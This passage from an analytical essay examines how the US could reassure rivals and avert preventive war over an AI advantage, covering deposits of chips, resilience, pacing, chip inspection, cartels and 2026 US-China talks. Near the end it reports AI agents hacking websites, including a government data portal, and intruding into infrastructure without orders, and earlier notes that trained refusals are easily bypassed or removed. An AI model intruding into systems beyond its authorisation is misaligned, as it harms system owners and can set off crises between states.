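| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Assets left with a third party |

Sunk and installment costs are poor signals of restraint. An aggressive government gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive war, because it expects to dominate everyone afterwards. It will bear any cost a peaceful government would, so a rival can't use these costs to tell the two apart.

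Tying hands and reducible costs can work because they affect what the United States would want to do once it was dominant. In Patell and Guest's model, they deter an aggressive government only if it would lose at least as much by breaking its promise as it would gain by trampling. That loss would have to be very large. Suppose the United States left $1 trillion with a neutral country, to forfeit if it broke its word. That is about 3 percent of what the American economy produces in a year, but only 0.3 percent of what an economy ten times larger would produce.

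Patell and Guest think AI chips might be a better deposit than money. The United States could keep a large number of chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. The arrangement could last indefinitely because Americans could still use the chips. The United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to strike the host and the country it was betraying at the same time. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that any American government would agree to this today.

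### How much reassurance a rival needs

Patell and Guest also work out how much doubt a rival can tolerate. Let c be the rival's losses from a preventive war, V its losses if the United States tramples it, and p the chance that a restrained United States turns aggressive by the time it has the advantage. The rival keeps the peace only if

p ≤ c / V

If war would cost the rival 30 and being trampled would cost it 100, it would tolerate up to a 30 percent chance of American aggression, assuming the advantage is certain to come. If the rival thought the advantage only 60 percent likely, it would tolerate up to a 50 percent chance of aggression, and at 30 percent or less, it would keep the peace whatever it believed about American intentions. A war with the United States might also cost a nuclear-armed rival nearly as much as being trampled, which would raise the threshold much further.

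However, the calculation treats everything short of trampling as harmless. In Fearon's model, the declining state fears a bad peace as well as conquest. Even if China felt sure of surviving, it might expect a dominant United States to dictate terms on Taiwan or trade. If the advantage were certain and that settlement meant a loss of 20, the highest chance of trampling China would accept would fall from 30 percent to 12.5 percent. A promise that covers only the rival's survival may therefore fail to prevent war, even if the rival fully believes it.

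### Making aggression impossible or awkward

A government can also try to make itself unable to trample a rival, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, American developers might build AI systems that cannot design new weapons, or that refuse every request to do so. A rival that believed this would have no reason to fear American AI, but no one can yet deliver such a guarantee. Users often get around trained refusals, and anyone with the model's files can cheaply remove them. Even a system that refused to work on weapons could make scientific discoveries with military uses, or help to build a successor without the restriction. Making the restriction permanent would also be dangerous, because the same method could lock in bad principles.

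Two of the proposed measures need no technical breakthrough. AI companies publish model specifications, documents that describe how they intend their systems to behave. Companies could add a rule to respect the sovereignty of other states, which the United States has already promised to do in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972. The US government could then commit to auditing any version without the rule and to changing the rule only through a public process. A rival that could test the systems companies sell would have some reason to believe this, but it could not test the versions the armed forces keep to themselves.

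Congress could also tighten its control over a first strike, an attack meant to prevent or severely limit retaliation. Presidents now order limited attacks without asking Congress first. They must report these attacks within 48 hours and, in principle, stop within 60 days, but they can keep some covert actions from most members for much longer. A law requiring consultation would give opponents of an attack a chance to object, though its wording would matter. For example, a 2014 reform bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation "involving members of the armed forces" that lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. That definition would exclude an attack carried out by AI systems in an afternoon, because the attack would be too short and would not involve members of the armed forces.

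This measure would make breaking the promise slower and more public, but not necessarily unpopular. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefited. Some measures could even alarm a rival. For example, new rules for secret AI-designed weapons might persuade it that such weapons were coming.

Patell and Guest conclude that no available measure is likely to be enough if a rival is certain that the United States will gain the advantage and wants to use it to trample others, though great political effort combined with technical breakthroughs might be. They think restraint is more practical against a rival with realistic doubts, because it has to lower the rival's fear only a little, and perhaps only until the rival expects to catch up. The rival could probably do nothing if the United States broke its promise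 of restraint after gaining the advantage. But if the rival attacked anyway, the United States would have lost little by promising restraint.

### Resilience

Resilience can prevent an attack even when reassurance fails, because it lowers a rival's estimate of its chances of success rather than changing its view of American intentions. In the earlier example, Arvany attacked only if it thought a war had at least a 78 percent chance of ending Belmor's rise. If Belmor could survive attacks well enough to bring that estimate below 78 percent, Arvany would not attack, even if it distrusted Belmor's assurances.

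RAND's AGI Rideout strategy, by Frelinger and Mueller, applies this to AI. The name recalls nuclear forces built to ride out an attack and then retaliate. The strategy aims to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whichever country gets there first, without trying to win the race or limit its pace. The United States would make its AI industry harder to knock out and develop ways to counter new weapons that rivals might build with AI. Those defences would also improve the later peace, because a country that can blunt its rival's new weapons loses less by coming second.

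Mazarr calls his alternative to MAIM "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind, and above all make its AI industry and society harder to disrupt. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for the promises to work alone. The promises would be a starting point, and resilience would protect each side if the other broke its word.

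Mazarr is confident partly because he expects superintelligence to emerge in thousands of small steps and to arrive in some fields long before others, so that no country would ever face a single moment of defeat. If he is wrong and one country pulls far ahead within months, the promises he proposes would come under strain just when they mattered most. His third measure may also lead to something much like a race, if each country invests enough to be sure of staying level.

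The value of dispersing and hardening data centres is easier to calculate. Suppose a project needs two sites to continue, and an attacker strikes every site, with the same independent chance of destroying each. The table shows the chance that fewer than two survive.

| Number of sites | Attacker destroys each site 80% of the time | Attacker destroys each site 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 75% |
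| 4 | 82% | 31% |
| 8 | 50% | 4% |

With two or four unprotected sites, the attacker's chance of success is above Arvany's 78 percent. Hardening two sites lowers it only to 75 percent and spreading the work over eight unprotected ones lowers it to 50 percent, but doing both makes an attack almost hopeless. The developer has to pay for six spare sites, though it can use them to serve customers in the meantime. The calculation overstates the defender's safety if all the sites run the same software, because one cyberattack might disable them all.

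The main objection to hardening, also raised in the debate over MAIM, is that it can look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Mazarr's list makes this problem worse because it includes concealing parts of the AI industry as well as protecting them. If China also concealed parts of its industry, it would be harder to achieve his goal of improving American intelligence on Chinese AI.

A government could make its purpose clearer by what it chose to protect, since spreading ordinary commercial computing across more sites is less alarming than burying a new cluster under a mountain. A July 2026 RAND paper also gives a reason for resilience that has little to do with rivals. As damaging AI incidents become more common, a country that manages them well may gain an advantage in the wider competition over AI.

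Resilience doesn't depend on cooperation, so it still works if the other side breaks every agreement. But it protects an aggressor as well as a cautious state. If a country with well-protected data centres made a bid for dominance, its rivals could no longer stop it by force. Mazarr would rely on the threat of retaliation to deter the worst uses of AI, which assumes that both countries could still retaliate.

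### A slower pace

Pacing AI development changes the shift in power itself. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, calling on governments to pace the development of the most advanced AI. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a newsletter post that followed an assessment of the letter, accepted that the evidence supports rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but found it less clear how much this automation would speed up AI progress or create severe risks. It recommended that governments define thresholds at which automated research becomes dangerous, and that AI companies face incentives to respond if they cross one.

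Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed this theme in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to a report that month by the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it.

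Worries about losing control of AI and about its misuse explain much of this, but a slower pace would also make preventive war less likely. In the earlier example, research ten times faster turned a six-month lag into five years of progress at today's pace. If both countries limited the speed-up to a factor of two, the same lag would amount to one year. The rival would still be six months behind, but it would have much less to fear from coming second. Each side would also have longer to offer concessions and see whether the other kept its word.

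The benefit depends on who slows down. If only American companies slowed down, the shift that China fears would shrink, much as Arvany would have less to fear if Belmor cancelled some of its ships. But Washington would then worry about being overtaken. President Trump has ruled out restrictions for now. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" and would not let anything control or stifle AI.

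Outside evaluators could help convince the American public that a company was keeping to an agreed pace. Beijing would have little reason to trust them unless it could help choose them or see their evidence, and American companies would be reluctant to allow either. A country that secretly worked at ten times today's pace while its rival kept to the agreed limit of twice today's pace would gain eight months of progress, measured at today's pace, for every month it went undetected. After three months it would be two years ahead. An agreement would therefore need a way to detect cheating within weeks and a way for the honest side to respond before the lead became decisive.

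### Checking how a rival uses its chips

Patell and Guest note that a rival checking American claims would need to confirm both that the AI systems it knows about follow the rules and that there are no powerful systems it doesn't know about. The second is harder to establish. It may require tracking large numbers of chips across a whole country.

Chips are the most promising thing to check, since a large training run needs thousands of them and few companies can make the best ones. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on. Inspectors would sample chips at random, and the developer would have to show that their snapshots came from declared training runs. If a country used 1 percent of its chips for a secret run, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least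 one. The same sample size would work for a hundred thousand chips or a million.

This works only for chips the inspectors know about. A country could hide chips bought before the agreement or smuggled in afterwards, and better algorithms would let a hidden cluster do more each year. Some researchers want to build limits into the chips themselves, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years. If AGI is close, the best verification methods may arrive too late.

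Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists who study arms control, argued in a 2023 article that agreements are difficult when outsiders cannot tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and the technology runs through much of the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors who look closely enough to catch cheating then also learn secrets. AI seems to have both features. Random checks on chips might reduce the problem if inspectors could confirm what a chip had done without seeing the model.

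### A cartel

In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe consider an AI cartel, in which the leading powers would cooperate to control the most advanced AI. The members could be rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons while building thousands of warheads aimed at each other. After India's first nuclear test in 1974, they joined other suppliers in restricting exports of nuclear equipment.

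A rival might find this promise easier to believe than most, because each leading power has its own reasons to keep advanced AI from terrorists and smaller states. Members could also monitor one another's exports of chips and equipment. But such a cartel would not address the shift in power that matters most for great-power war, because the United States and China could keep everyone else out and still race each other. To reduce that danger, they would have to share results or stay roughly level, which neither has offered to do.

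Countries outside the cartel would face a worse future, which would give Russia more reason to steal or sabotage members' AI. One member could also quickly break the cartel by publishing a model, since nobody can recall the copies once they have spread around the world. Chinese companies already publish many of their best models. Xi has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies that includes Russia and India, and has said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He may mean this mainly as a criticism of the United States, but a cartel would require him to stop promoting open-source AI.

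Sharing between the great powers has a discouraging precedent. In 1946 the United States offered to place atomic energy under an international authority and to give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each side wanted the other to act first and bear the risk of a broken promise, and the negotiations failed. An agreement to share advanced AI would raise the same problem.

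### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have begun with far more modest steps. Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observed in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for a line to report AI incidents. Both governments then confirmed the line and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Their statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, where the Chinese government wrote "AI".

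In a speech on 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared dangers and prevent misunderstandings. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. This would not oblige either side to slow down, but it could eventually help with verification, since two governments that test models in the same way can compare results.

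Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, as reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more vaguely that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding goes further if Bessent's account is right. But neither country can see inside the other's command systems, and each would probably learn of a violation by the other only during a war.

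The incident line is more useful for averting preventive attacks, because it deals with false alarms. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche raised the example of AI agents breaking into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure without orders. OpenAI's agents had already hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. LaRoche said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A caller could explain what had happened and offer evidence, such as the agents' records. But a government that had carried out sabotage could use the same line to call it an accident, so the evidence would matter more than the explanation.

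In the same article the investor Stephen Wu pointed out that a line's value depends on what counts as an incident and on who answers. In February 2023, for example, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The military channels have been working better lately. *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes talks on crisis communication held in Washington in early November and an agreement between the presidents to draw up a plan for "strategic stability".

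None of this changes the expected shift in power. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considered an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chan thought Trump's confidence that the United States was ahead made him more willing to talk. That confidence could also make China more worried about what the talks leave out.

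According to Patell and Guest, regular meetings are useful because they let each side renew its assurances and notice if the other's aims begin to change, since a single assurance is weak evidence of what a government will want in five years. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
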